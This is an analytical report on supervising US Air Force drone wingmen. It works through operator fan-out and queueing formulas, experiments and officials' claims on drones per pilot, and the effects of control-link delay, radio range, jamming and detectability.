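Trust in subordinates is the hardest factor to judge. The American ideal of decentralized execution rests on what CSIS calls "a culture of trust". China's armed forces have a reputation for tighter central control. The GJ-11's ground cabin is consistent with that reputation, while the J-20S plan would give a lot of freedom to the person in the fighter's back seat. But the links that bring the J-20S information from ground radars could also let a headquarters watch that person's decisions and overrule them.

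## How many drones one person can supervise

How well each control position works depends partly on how many drones one person can supervise from it. Engineers began studying this question with ground robots in the early 2000s, and their method starts with two lengths of time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a controller can leave a drone alone before it stops doing its job well enough. Interaction time (IT) is how long the controller takes to give one order, including time spent studying the screen and deciding what to do.

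### The fan-out formula

Suppose a drone on patrol can go 60 seconds without a new order, and each order takes 10 seconds. After dealing with one drone, the controller has 60 seconds before it needs anything else, which is enough time to give orders to six others. One controller can therefore keep seven drones going:

fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7

The idea comes from Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, they asked how much of a person's attention one robot takes. In the example, a drone takes 10 seconds out of every 70, or one-seventh, so one person can again supervise seven drones. Olsen and Goodrich called the other six-sevenths free time, which the person can use for more drones or for a different job, such as flying a fighter.

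In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood also used the formula in reverse, to work out how much effort each order takes. An observer can time how long a pilot touches a tablet, but can't see how long the pilot spent thinking about the drone beforehand. If a full-time controller can manage only three drones, and each needs an order once a minute, then each order must take about 20 seconds. If tapping the screen takes only three of those seconds, a better touchscreen would save very little time.

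Neglect time is harder to determine because it depends on how well the drone has to perform. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the term "neglect tolerance" for how well a robot performs without attention. A drone circling behind the fighters with spare missiles may need no attention for an hour, while one tracking enemy aircraft may need a new order as soon as they turn. An air force can therefore raise the calculated number of drones per person by expecting less of each drone.

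### What a pilot can spare

The formula assumes that the drones get all of the person's attention. A ground controller can give them that, and so can the second crew member of a two-seat fighter if they have no other duties. An F-22 pilot can't, because they also have to fly and fight. If that leaves 30 percent of their attention for the drones, they can manage 30 percent of seven, or about two.

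Both figures fall in a fight, because the situation changes faster and the drones need orders more often. If neglect time drops to 15 seconds, the full-time controller can manage 2.5 drones and the pilot 0.75. A single drone then needs 10 seconds of attention out of every 25, or 40 percent, but the pilot can give only 30 percent, so the drone would spend part of the fight following an order that no longer made sense.

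The pilot would probably also have less attention to spare in a fight. With only 10 percent left for the drones, the pilot's figure would be 0.25.

The pilot may need less time for each order, though, because they already know what the F-22s are about to do. If that cuts interaction time from 10 seconds to five, the pilot can just about manage one drone in a fight.

| Situation | Full-time controller | Pilot with 30 percent to spare |
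|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol: NT 60 seconds, IT 10 seconds | 7 | 2.1 |
| Fight: NT 15 seconds, IT 10 seconds | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Fight with quicker orders: NT 15 seconds, IT 5 seconds | 4 | 1.2 |

The times in this table are invented, and the air force hasn't published real ones for its drones. But the table shows why one successful flight is weak evidence of how many drones a pilot can supervise. A pilot who easily directs two drones on a quiet patrol may be unable to direct even one in combat.

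### Drones that have to wait

The formula also assumes that the drones take turns, each needing an order just as the controller finishes with the last one. Real drones would need orders at unpredictable times. If seven drones each need an order after about 60 seconds on average, but at random times, a standard queueing calculation shows that a drone waits nearly 16 seconds on average for the controller. The controller would still be idle almost a fifth of the time, because sometimes several drones need orders at once and sometimes none do.

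Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, corrected the formula for delays like these. Drones wait in a queue while the operator deals with others. They wait while the operator gets reacquainted with their situation. They also wait when the operator has lost track of events and hasn't noticed that they need help. The correction adds waiting time (WT) to interaction time:

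fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If the controller takes five seconds to notice each request, fan-out falls from 7 to 5 in the patrol example and from 2.5 to 2 in the fight.

More automation shortens only some of these waits. Cummings and Mitchell studied a highly automated system that used "management by exception", in which the software carries out its plan unless the operator objects. Although this should nearly eliminate the queue, operators still took time to notice that something had changed. That delay alone reduced the number of drones one person could handle by 36 percent, compared with the formula without waiting. The same cut would take the controller on a quiet patrol from seven drones to about four and a half.

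The 36 percent figure comes from a simulation nearly twenty years old, and today's software needs less human input. The problem still applies to a fighter pilot, who has to look away from the drones far more often than an operator at a desk does.

### Four controllers, one queue

Ground controllers can shorten the wait by sharing the work, which pilots mostly can't do. Researchers have long treated drone supervisors like bank tellers serving a line of customers. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator directs a mixed team of aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles against several enemies at once.

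Suppose four controllers each supervise their own drones. The drones' requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle, averaging 10 seconds. If each drone sends a request about every 70 seconds, a controller with five drones is busy about 70 percent of the time. In this kind of queue, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by the share of time the controller is busy and divided by the share the controller is idle. Here that is 10 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 23 seconds.

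If the same four people instead share one line of requests from all 20 drones, with whoever is free taking the next, each controller is still busy 70 percent of the time. But a request waits only if all four are busy at once, which happens about 43 percent of the time. When they are all busy, one of them finishes about every 2.5 seconds. Requests that have to wait reach a controller in about 8.3 seconds on average, and the average wait across all requests is about 3.6 seconds.

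The four controllers do no more work than before, but the drones' average wait falls from 23 seconds to 3.6 because no controller sits idle while a colleague has three drones waiting. In a fight where a drone can be left alone for only 15 seconds, the longer wait would make the drones close to useless, while the shorter one might be tolerable.

One F-22 pilot could take over the drones of another pilot in the formation for a minute, but both pilots tend to be busy at the same moments because the same enemy is shooting at them.

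### When sharing stops working

Pooling requires every controller to be able to handle any drone. A controller who picks up an unfamiliar drone has to find out what it is doing and why, and what the previous controller planned for it. If this adds three seconds to each request, the controllers go from 70 percent busy to 91 percent, and the average wait in the shared line rises from 3.6 seconds to about 29. That is longer than the 23-second wait when they worked separately.

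That small delay removes most of the benefit of sharing, so how the controllers share matters a great deal. They could each keep their own drones and help one another only when someone has a backlog, or two people could follow the same group of drones so that either can step in without a briefing. Both arrangements lose some of the reduction in waiting time, but controllers less often have to handle drones they haven't been following.

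Pooling also helps much less in an emergency that affects every drone. The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently, so one controller can be free while another is busy. If an enemy attack makes all 20 drones request orders at once, four controllers who each take 10 seconds per drone will need 50 seconds to answer them all. The last four drones will wait 40 seconds with or without pooling.

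Emergencies of this kind are normal in an air battle, and they matter more than the average wait. To handle them, a ground team would need extra people who have little to do on an ordinary day, which would reduce the savings that make ground control attractive.

### What the experiments found

Wing, which delivers packages by small drone, worked with Oregon State University to test whether its pilots could supervise many more aircraft than usual. In the experiment, reported in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six of the company's pilots used its normal control screens, which showed simulated drones over the Dallas area.

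Each pilot did two one-hour sessions. The researchers aimed to have 25 to 30 drones in the air during the first and 80 to 100 during the second. Quiet periods alternated with disruptions, first one crewed aircraft passing through the area, then two at once, then bad weather. The pilots wore eye trackers, chest straps and other sensors. The researchers used the readings to estimate workload on a scale of 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

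Adding drones did not significantly change the pilots' overall workload, which generally stayed in the normal range. Their situational awareness was good or very good throughout. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that pilots do worse with more drones.

The formula would have predicted much the same result, because Wing's drones fly their own routes and rarely need an order. If each drone needs 10 seconds of attention once every 20 minutes, the formula gives 121 drones per person. People tire when aircraft often need their attention, and the experiment is good evidence that the number of aircraft in the sky doesn't tire them by itself.

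The experiment also has weaknesses as a test of that theory. With six pilots, a real difference in workload could easily fail to reach statistical significance. All of them did the session with fewer drones first, so practice may have made the harder session feel easier. The right response to bad weather was to pause operations, which a pilot can't do in the middle of a fight.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students recordings of simulated searches by several small drones. The drones explained their actions on screen, such as flying lower because of mist, but they sometimes made mistakes. One, for example, mistook a ball for a person and followed it. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students couldn't understand or check all of them.

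The students were taking a class on drone software, so they weren't complete beginners, but they were looking at an early design. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the display so that a drone gave a detailed explanation only when its software had low confidence. This saves attention, but it won't help when the software is wrong and its confidence is high.

The air force's Experimental Operations Unit wants some of these explanations to come after the flight. Its commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots should be able to ask a language model why the drone acted as it did, much as they now debrief one another. A pilot who learns on the ground how the software behaves may need to check it less in the air, which would lengthen neglect time without adding anything to the screen.

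None of these experiments put the supervisor in danger or in a moving aircraft, which is typical of the field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines. The review found that most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited real-world application.

### Fighter pilots in simulators

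Fighter pilots have directed several drones at once in simulators. Defense News' *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (2026) describes one such exercise at a navy center in Maryland, in which pilots used tablets like the one in the F-22 tests. According to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*, the pilots fought complex threats in a highly realistic virtual battle. But the navy did not say how many drones they directed or give any measure of their workload.

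Frank Kendall, who launched the drone program as secretary of the air force, said in July 2026 that crews with drones in the air force's simulations were "beating the crap out of the guys without them". Those crews also weren't losing any crewed fighters, according to Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026).

If Kendall is right, pilots can direct enough drones to make a large difference, at least in a simulator. This supports cockpit control, because a drone that overwhelmed its pilot would not be worth having. But the comparison was between having drones and not having them. Extra aircraft with missiles should help whoever directs them, and the same drones might have done even better with a controller on the ground.

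The flight evidence covers only one drone per pilot, the number used in all three F-22 tests. Gen. Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said in March 2023 that pilots should learn to work with one drone before the air force asked them to control two or more, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### From two drones per fighter to eight

Officials and manufacturers have named much larger numbers. In March 2023, Kendall based the plan for 1,000 drones on assigning two to each of 500 fighters, according to Janes. By September 2024, he was talking about starting with three to five drones per crewed aircraft and then going to "bigger numbers than that".

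Jim Taiclet, the head of Lockheed Martin, said in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones. On the same day, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, who led planning for the air force's future forces, said that pilots could handle more drones than the service had once thought. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports both remarks and adds that a Mitchell Institute paper had suggested six or seven in late 2022.

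The formula shows how independent the drones would have to be for one pilot to supervise these numbers of them. The last column of the table gives the neglect time each drone would need if the pilot could spare 30 percent of their attention and each order took 10 seconds.

| Source of the number | Drones per fighter | Neglect time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's 2023 purchase plan | 2 | About 1 minute |
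| Kendall's starting range, 2024 | 3 to 5 | 1½ to just over 2½ minutes |
| Mitchell Institute, 2022 | 6 or 7 | Just over 3 to just under 4 minutes |
| Lockheed Martin, 2025 | 8 | Just over 4 minutes |

A drone flying to a meeting point can easily go four minutes without supervision, but four minutes is a very long time in air combat. Two jets closing at 20 miles a minute would get 80 miles closer in that time. A pilot with eight drones would have to give most of them an order and let them carry it out on their own.

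These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Kendall used two drones per fighter to work out how many to buy, and an air force may buy more drones than it expects to have in the air at once. Taiclet was talking about what the F-35's equipment can do, and a jet may be able to exchange messages with eight drones even if its pilot can keep track of only three.

Higher ratios are attractive because they add combat power without adding fighters. At eight drones per fighter, directing all 500 planned drones at once would take 63 fighters, rather than the 250 needed at two drones per fighter. Kunkel said that larger groups also create new "dilemmas" for an enemy, who has to decide which of many aircraft to shoot at.

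Kunkel said the air force found that "simple autonomy, simple algorithms" reduced the pilot's workload enough, although it had expected to need complex algorithms and a lot of artificial intelligence. This is plausible if the drones have simple jobs. Kendall described the first drones as weapons carriers that are "all the same", and a weapons carrier can follow a fighter for a long time without new orders.

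Later models may need more of the pilot's attention. Kendall expects the next group to carry sensors and perhaps jammers, which would give the pilot more information to interpret and more decisions to make. A pilot may therefore be able to supervise fewer scout drones than drones that mainly carry missiles.

### Cropsey's warning

On December 1, 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey gave a much less optimistic account at a military simulation conference. Speaking generally, he said the load on operators was "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything the air force needed in real time. He then turned to the drones and said the service would "risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" if it wasn't careful, Trevithick reports.

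Cropsey compared the solution to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. The air force hasn't finished the job until pilots find it largely intuitive to decide where to point, what to shoot and where to go next.

This is hard to reconcile with Kunkel's optimism, but the two generals may have been thinking of different kinds of workload. Kunkel was talking about giving orders to drones, which better software can make quick and rare. Cropsey was worried about all the information that drones and other sensors send back. An F-22 pilot with four drones gets four more views of the battle and has to combine them before deciding anything. This could lengthen interaction time even as the tablet gets easier to use.

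Timing may also explain some of the difference. Kunkel spoke before either American drone had flown, when the evidence came from simulations and stand-in aircraft. Cropsey spoke after more than a year of flights with the real drones. But neither gave measurements, and Cropsey didn't say how many drones would be too many. His warning suggests that the air force doesn't consider the workload problem solved, though it doesn't show that pilots have failed at the task.

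The warning applies to ground controllers as well, since they would see even more data than a pilot, although they can share it out.

### Drones that coordinate among themselves

The calculations so far assume that each drone needs separate supervision. If the drones can divide up a job among themselves, the pilot can give one order to the whole group. Two controllers with four drones each would then supervise one group apiece.

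Software for flying several drones together is advancing quickly. Shield AI (2026) says its Hivemind software first flew one navy target jet in August 2025 and two together that December. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Hivemind made its first formation flight with several air force CCAs on October 26, 2026. The company announced the flight in November.

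The pilot in the fight had 30 percent of their attention to spare, which wasn't enough to manage even one drone. Grouping four drones under one order doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the group still requires 10 seconds of attention every 25 seconds, or 40 percent.

The group also has to need fewer orders. If the four drones can rearrange themselves when the enemy turns, the pilot may be able to leave them alone for longer. Increasing neglect time by eight seconds, to about 23 seconds, raises the number of drones the pilot can supervise from less than one to four.

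A group order may take longer than an order to one drone, because the pilot has to picture what all four will do. If it takes 15 seconds, the drones have to operate without the pilot's input for 35 seconds. The pilot also can't group every decision. If a person has to approve each missile, four drones with four targets still need four approvals, probably within the same few seconds. A mistaken group order also sends all four drones to the wrong place.

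The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) in the mid-2010s to let one person direct a group of drones. In tests in Arizona, a mission commander gave objectives to as many as six real drones and two dozen simulated ones. The drones shared information and divided up the work, even when testers cut their communications.

CODE is good evidence that drones can coordinate a mission with few orders from a person. But its drones were small propeller aircraft, and the commander didn't also have to fly a fighter. The October 2026 flight moved this kind of teamwork to the jets the air force is buying. To learn how this affects the pilot, testers would have to count how often the person in charge stepped in.

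Simulated groups are already much larger. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes layered software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. One layer plans ahead, another turns the plan into specific decisions, and the lowest carries them out. Separate software checks each important action against fixed limits. A person sets the goals and approves consequential actions.

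With that arrangement, the size of the team hardly matters as long as everything goes to plan, but the person becomes the bottleneck when many aircraft need approval at once. Better coordination may therefore make quiet periods easier without helping much in the worst moments, when a pilot has the least attention to give. It also helps ground controllers, so it raises the number of drones per person in both places and doesn't show whether that person should be in the cockpit or on the ground.

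### A trial that would settle it

The air force could answer most of this by having the same crews fly the same missions under different kinds of control. In one version, F-22 pilots would direct the drones alone. In the others, a second crew member would direct them, ground controllers would each direct their own drones, or a ground team would handle requests from a shared queue. Each version would use one, two, four and eight drones, with orders given to individual drones in some runs and to groups in others.

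Every mission should start quietly and then develop problems. An enemy formation might split, a drone might misinterpret an order, or several drones might simultaneously request permission to fire. The crews shouldn't know when the problems will occur, and they should fly the versions in random order so that practice doesn't favor the last one.

Testers would record how long each drone waited for an order, how many requests the crew missed, and whether the orders still made sense when they arrived. From these records they could work out real neglect and interaction times. They would also need to count the enemy aircraft shot down and the fighters lost, because a pilot might keep four drones fully busy but neglect the radar and be killed.

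Testers would have to do most of these runs in simulators. Suppose a fighter is lost in 10 percent of missions under one kind of control and 5 percent under another. Testers would need more than 400 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is far too many for real aircraft, but NAVAIR says pilots can fly more sorties in a week in its simulator than in a year on outdoor ranges.

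A simulator can't reproduce the physical strain or fear of combat, so the air force would then need to repeat the most informative cases in the air. Red Flag would be a good place to do that. Jensen wants to take the drones there as soon as possible, and Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the air force's Warfare Center, has said officials will watch how the pilots respond as well as how the drones perform.

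Kendall is looking forward to seeing the drones at Red Flag but worries that the air force will use early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat". Enthusiasts, on the other hand, might explain away any bad result. The air force could guard against both by setting a passing standard for cockpit control before the first flight, with a minimum number of drones a pilot must manage and a maximum number of missed requests.

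## Delay, range and jamming on the control link

A controller with attention to spare still has to reach the drones by radio. The signal takes time to travel and fades with distance, and an enemy can jam it or trace it to the sender. Delay matters less than the other problems for a drone that flies itself, though it is the most obvious objection to directing drones from far away.

### Where the time goes

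A controller's response to an event takes at least one radio round trip, because the drone's report must reach the controller before the controller can send an order back. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. On a direct link of 50 kilometers (31 miles), the round trip takes about 0.3 milliseconds.

A satellite makes the path longer. With a low-orbit satellite directly overhead at 550 kilometers, the drone's report and the controller's order each travel up and back down, a total of 2,200 kilometers that takes about 7 milliseconds. A geostationary satellite, which stays over one spot on the equator, orbits at 35,786 kilometers, so the same round trip takes about 0.48 seconds.

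Real links are slower than this. In *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance*, Ullah, Borgianni and colleagues (2025) measured the delay from laptops aboard two airliners that used Starlink, SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites. The median round trip took 23 milliseconds to a ground station in Germany and 62 over the Pacific, with a ground station in Tokyo. At 4,900 kilometers from Tokyo, it typically took about 86 milliseconds, of which distance explains fewer than 40. The researchers suspect that queues and roundabout routing caused the rest. Other in-flight services, most of which rely on higher satellites, took 703 to 757 milliseconds.

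On a satellite link, the location of the ground station can affect delay more than the distance between the two users. In *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025), messages from the Finnish city of Oulu to Helsinki and back took 15 milliseconds by land line and 85 by Starlink, which was using ground stations in Germany or Belgium. A controller close to a drone could therefore still depend on a ground station in another country.

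The delay also varies from moment to moment. *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes a 15-second cycle in Starlink's delay, with spikes when the connection switches satellites. A drone's software has to handle those spikes as well as the average delay.

Military links add time for encryption and processing at each end. On some networks, aircraft also take turns to transmit, so a message may have to wait for its slot. The air force hasn't published these delays for its drones, so the table uses an assumed total of a tenth of a second. It also uses the earlier patrol example's assumption that the controller takes 10 seconds to read the screen, decide and give the order.

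| Part of the delay | Direct radio, 50 km | Low-orbit satellite | Geostationary satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal travel, minimum | 0.3 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds | 480 milliseconds |
| Relays, routing and queues | None | 16 to 79 milliseconds | About 225 to 280 milliseconds |
| Encryption and processing (assumed) | 100 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| Controller's reaction (assumed) | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
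| Total | 10.1 seconds | 10.1 to 10.2 seconds | 10.8 to 10.9 seconds |

The relay figures are the measured round-trip times minus the minimum travel time. They come from passenger internet services, so a military network could add less or more delay.

Even over the slowest satellite link, the whole response takes only about 7 percent longer than over direct radio. In the earlier example of an enemy formation splitting in two, a ground controller lost thirty seconds working out what the pilot wanted, about forty times the delay that the geostationary satellite adds. The pilot's speed advantage comes mostly from already understanding the situation, and very little from the radio.

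### Flying by stick and flying by order

Two aircraft closing at 600 meters a second cover 1,200 meters, or about three-quarters of a mile, in two seconds. A pilot flying a drone by hand with a two-second delay would be steering against an enemy who had already moved. Each movement of the stick also depends on the result of the last one, so the errors build up.

For *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 dogfights in a virtual reality simulator that delayed the aircraft's response to the controls by up to 1.25 seconds. A quarter-second delay made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. With longer delays they rolled too far or not far enough, and from three-quarters of a second they also struggled to control their speed. In trials before the experiment, the aircraft often hit the ground when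 the delay was 1.5 seconds or longer.

Thirtyacre scored each fight from 1, for a pilot directly behind the enemy, to −1, for a pilot directly in front. The longest delay lowered the average score by about 0.4 in fast fights and nearly 0.5 in slow ones. Most pilots still had the advantage, but their simulated jet could turn much harder than the enemy's. In an evenly matched fight, a drop of 0.4 would probably get the drone shot down.

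Thirtyacre cites a 2005 estimate that satellite control links take 0.25 to 1 second each way. The fastest of those links would have twice the delay that pilots tolerated easily, and the slowest would exceed the delay at which they crashed. Pilots therefore could not dogfight by hand over a traditional satellite link.

Low-orbit satellites weaken this argument. A round trip of 62 milliseconds, plus a tenth of a second for encryption and processing, is still under a quarter of a second. General Atomics' *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* reports that a low-orbit link on a Reaper cut the delay enough for use in every phase of flight, which would include the landings that once needed a crew beside the runway. But an enemy will try hardest to break the link during a dogfight, and a drone that a person is flying manually can't survive losing it for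 even a few seconds.

Drone wingmen avoid the problem because onboard software makes the fast corrections. It reads the drone's sensors and moves the control surfaces many times a second without using the radio. Holding formation, as several CCAs did in the flight Stassis describes, takes constant small adjustments, but the person in charge only has to decide where the group should go.

A late directive usually does little harm. In half a second, a drone flying at 500 miles an hour travels about 110 meters, which makes no difference to an order to patrol an area twenty miles wide. Delay matters more for an attack order, because the picture on the controller's screen is slightly out of date. Over a typical geostationary link, a target closing at 600 meters a second would move about 450 meters during the round trip. The controller therefore has to specify a target that the drone's sensors are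 tracking, rather than a point on a map, which would already be wrong.

### How far a direct link reaches

The curve of the Earth limits the range of a direct link. A ground antenna can reach a drone at 30,000 feet from about 245 miles away, and a fighter at the same height as the drone can reach it from about 490. The fighter's advantage is proportionally larger if the drone flies low to hide from radar. The ground antenna can reach a drone at 1,000 feet from about 45 miles away, while a fighter still at 30,000 feet can reach it from about 290.

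These are upper limits, and mountains or weak transmitters can reduce the actual range. The radio that launch crews use for the Predator and Reaper reaches only about 170 miles from the base, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*. A fighter's own body can also block the signal when the jet banks, and a pilot in combat can't fly level just to keep the antenna pointed at a drone.

A command center needs a relay to direct drones beyond the horizon. Fighters already carry Link 16, a datalink that American and allied forces share, and the Pentagon has worked on sending it from space. In November 2023, its Space Development Agency transmitted Link 16 signals from low-orbit satellites to a ground test site (Albon, 2023, *Space Development Agency demonstrates Link 16 satellite connectivity*). Receiving the signal is easier at a fixed site than in a maneuvering jet, but the test was a step toward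 using Link 16 to reach aircraft beyond the horizon.

### How a jammer wins

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver is listening to. Whether the drone can still make out its orders depends on how strong the noise is compared with the controller's signal when both arrive:

jammer-to-signal ratio = (Pj × Gj ÷ Dj²) ÷ (Pc × Gc ÷ Dc²)

P is the transmitter's power. G is antenna gain, a measure of how well the antennas concentrate the signal along the path to the drone. D is the distance to the drone, j stands for the jammer, and c stands for the controller. Distance is squared because a signal spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance.

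If the controller is 40 kilometers from the drone and a jammer with equal power and gain is 200 kilometers away, the drone receives the controller's signal 25 times as strongly as the jammer's, because the jammer is five times as far away and received power falls with the square of distance. This advantage is the best technical argument for putting the controller in a nearby fighter.

But a truck on the ground can carry a much bigger transmitter than a fighter. With 100 times the power, the same jammer's signal would reach the drone four times as strong as the pilot's order. A jammer of equal power can also have the advantage if it is closer to the drone than the fighter is. If the drone flies 100 kilometers ahead of an F-22 and 50 kilometers from the jammer, the jamming is again four times as strong as the order. The F-22 is 150 kilometers from the jammer and still receives the drone's reports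 at more than twice the strength of the jamming, so the pilot could watch the drone but be unable to redirect it.

Radios can resist jamming by jumping among many frequencies in a pattern the enemy doesn't know. If a jammer has to cover 100 channels to block a radio that uses one at a time, only a hundredth of its power reaches the channel in use. A receiver can therefore tolerate some jamming, so the calculation shows how much a position helps but not exactly when the link will fail.

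Satellite links need directional antennas to resist jamming, because a jammer can be much closer to the drone than the satellite is. Without them, the signal from a jammer 200 kilometers away would reach the drone nearly eight times as strong as the signal from an equally powerful satellite 550 kilometers overhead, and about 32,000 times as strong as the signal from a geostationary one. The drone's antenna faces the sky, and the jammer is usually below it or near the horizon. If the antenna picks up signals from the satellite's direction 1,000 times as well as signals from the jammer's, the low-orbit satellite's signal will be about 130 times stronger than the jammer's. The geostationary satellite's signal would still be 32 times weaker than the jammer's, so the satellite needs a more tightly focused beam or the drone needs a more directional dish.

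An enemy can also jam the satellite itself. A jammer on the ground beside the controller's terminal is as far from the satellite as the terminal is, so the controller's signal has no advantage from being closer. The satellite's antenna has to separate the two signals by direction, which is difficult when the transmitters are close together.

### Starlink under attack

Russia's Volna Kupol Garant jammer works this way, overloading the satellites' receiving antennas, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *New Russian electronic warfare system aims directly at Starlink satellites*. Ukrainian crews fly most of their medium-range strike drones through Starlink, which people had considered largely immune to jamming.

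An adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry told Reuters that each system could disrupt the connection over about 20 square kilometers and that Ukraine had detected about ten. Hunder (2026) reported in *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* that one Ukrainian regiment helped hit two of them, one within hours of its discovery. A crew commander said the drones flew without problems as soon as the jammer was gone.

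If the affected area is a circle, it is about five kilometers across. A jet at 500 miles an hour would cross it in roughly 22 seconds, much faster than Ukraine's propeller drones can. That would only briefly interrupt the link to a drone wingman on patrol. But the Russians put these jammers near the places they want to protect, so the interruption would come as the drone reached its target. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that an enemy can jam low-orbit satellites and that a powerful jammer is easy to find.

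Iran's jamming affected a much larger area. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* reports that Starlink connections in the region fell by up to 80 percent at times between February 28 and April 30, 2026. Many of the users were Iranian civilians, whose terminals may be easier to block than military ones. The article also reports interference with satellite navigation on about 1,100 ships near the Strait of Hormuz. A drone has to know its position to follow an order to "patrol here", so interfering with its navigation can sometimes stop it from carrying out the order even when the control link works.

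A satellite company can also disrupt a control link. On the night of October 14, 2026, SpaceX restricted the military accounts that Ukraine uses, without warning and at the request of the White House, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Drones began losing their connection above a certain speed, which varied from 72 to 161 kilometers an hour. SpaceX raised the limit to 160 the next day, but the service hadn't fully recovered by October 16. A Ukrainian specialist interviewed by Militarnyi suspected political pressure but didn't rule out a software fault.

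Any drone wingman flies far faster than those limits allow. The US government is unlikely to ask for its own air force to be cut off, but an ally that controlled its drones through an American network would have to consider that it might be. A direct radio link from a fighter doesn't carry this risk.

### What a transmission gives away

An enemy might detect any order a pilot sends by radio. A stealthy fighter's shape and coatings reduce the radar energy it reflects, but they don't hide its radio transmissions. An enemy may detect an order from much farther away than radar could detect the fighter, because a radar signal fades on the way to the fighter and again on the way back, while the order fades only on the way to the listener. With two receivers in different places, the enemy can then work out roughly where the fighter is.

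The pilot could transmit at lower power to be harder to detect. If enemy receivers can detect a signal from 400 kilometers away, cutting its power to a hundredth reduces that range to 40 kilometers. But a weaker signal is also easier to jam. In the example with the pilot 40 kilometers from the drone and the jammer 200 kilometers from it, the pilot's 25-to-1 advantage would become a 4-to-1 disadvantage.

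A narrow beam helps with both problems because it puts more of the power on the drone and less everywhere else. But a drone wingman often flies between the fighter and the enemy, so a beam aimed at the drone may also point at the enemy. A beam to a satellite points upward, which makes it harder for receivers on the ground or in other aircraft to detect.

Pilots can also keep their transmissions short. An order to patrol an area contains very little data, and the pilot can receive the drone's reports without sending anything. If plans change often during a fight, though, the pilot has to send more orders, and each one gives the enemy another chance to find the fighter.

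If a ground controller directed the drone, the fighter would not have to transmit. The drone still would, but losing it would matter less to the air force than losing an F-22 and its pilot. General Atomics has tried something similar with its MQ-20 Avenger. In a test that restricted sensor emissions, a network of control stations directed the drone from beyond line of sight, according to the company's *Latest GA Autonomous Jet Demo Features Live Air-to-Air Engagement Capability*. In a large exercise, the Avenger used a low-orbit satellite link and followed airborne targets by their heat, without switching on a radar, according to its *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing*.

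The ground controller also needs to know what the pilot intends, which is harder when the fighter stays silent. If the F-22s are about to turn south, the pilot has to transmit that or leave the controller to guess. Ground control therefore hides the fighter best when the drone's job doesn't depend closely on what the pilot does next.

Outsiders can't tell how serious the risk is. Unmanned Systems Technology (2022) describes a satellite modem for the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, with modes that make its signals harder to intercept or detect. It gives no detection range, and neither does the public material on the F-22 flights.

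### Missiles at the other end of the link

On June 23, 2025, an Iranian missile attack on Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar destroyed an American satellite dish in a military communications network (The Aviationist, *Iranian Attack Destroyed U.S. Satellite Communications Dish at Al Udeid Air Base*, 2025). An adviser to Iran's supreme leader said the attack had cut off the base's communications (Marine Corps Times, 2025). The adviser was probably exaggerating, since a large base has more than one way to communicate.

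The war that began in February 2026 did far more damage. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites (*Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These included two satellite communications sites at Al Udeid and a dish at the Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. In Kuwait, an Iranian drone killed six Americans at a tactical operations center with little overhead protection.

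The Iranians also hit an E-3 radar aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia. Crews had apparently parked it repeatedly in the same place on an unprotected taxiway. Airborne controllers and fighter pilots both need airfields, so attacks on bases threaten every kind of controller, although a pilot already in the air can keep directing a drone after a missile hits the base.

These attacks are strong evidence that an enemy can hit fixed antennas and headquarters at known locations, but weaker evidence that doing so would stop an air campaign. Experts the Post consulted did not think the strikes had significantly limited the American bombing of Iran, and commanders had moved most people out of range at the start of the war.

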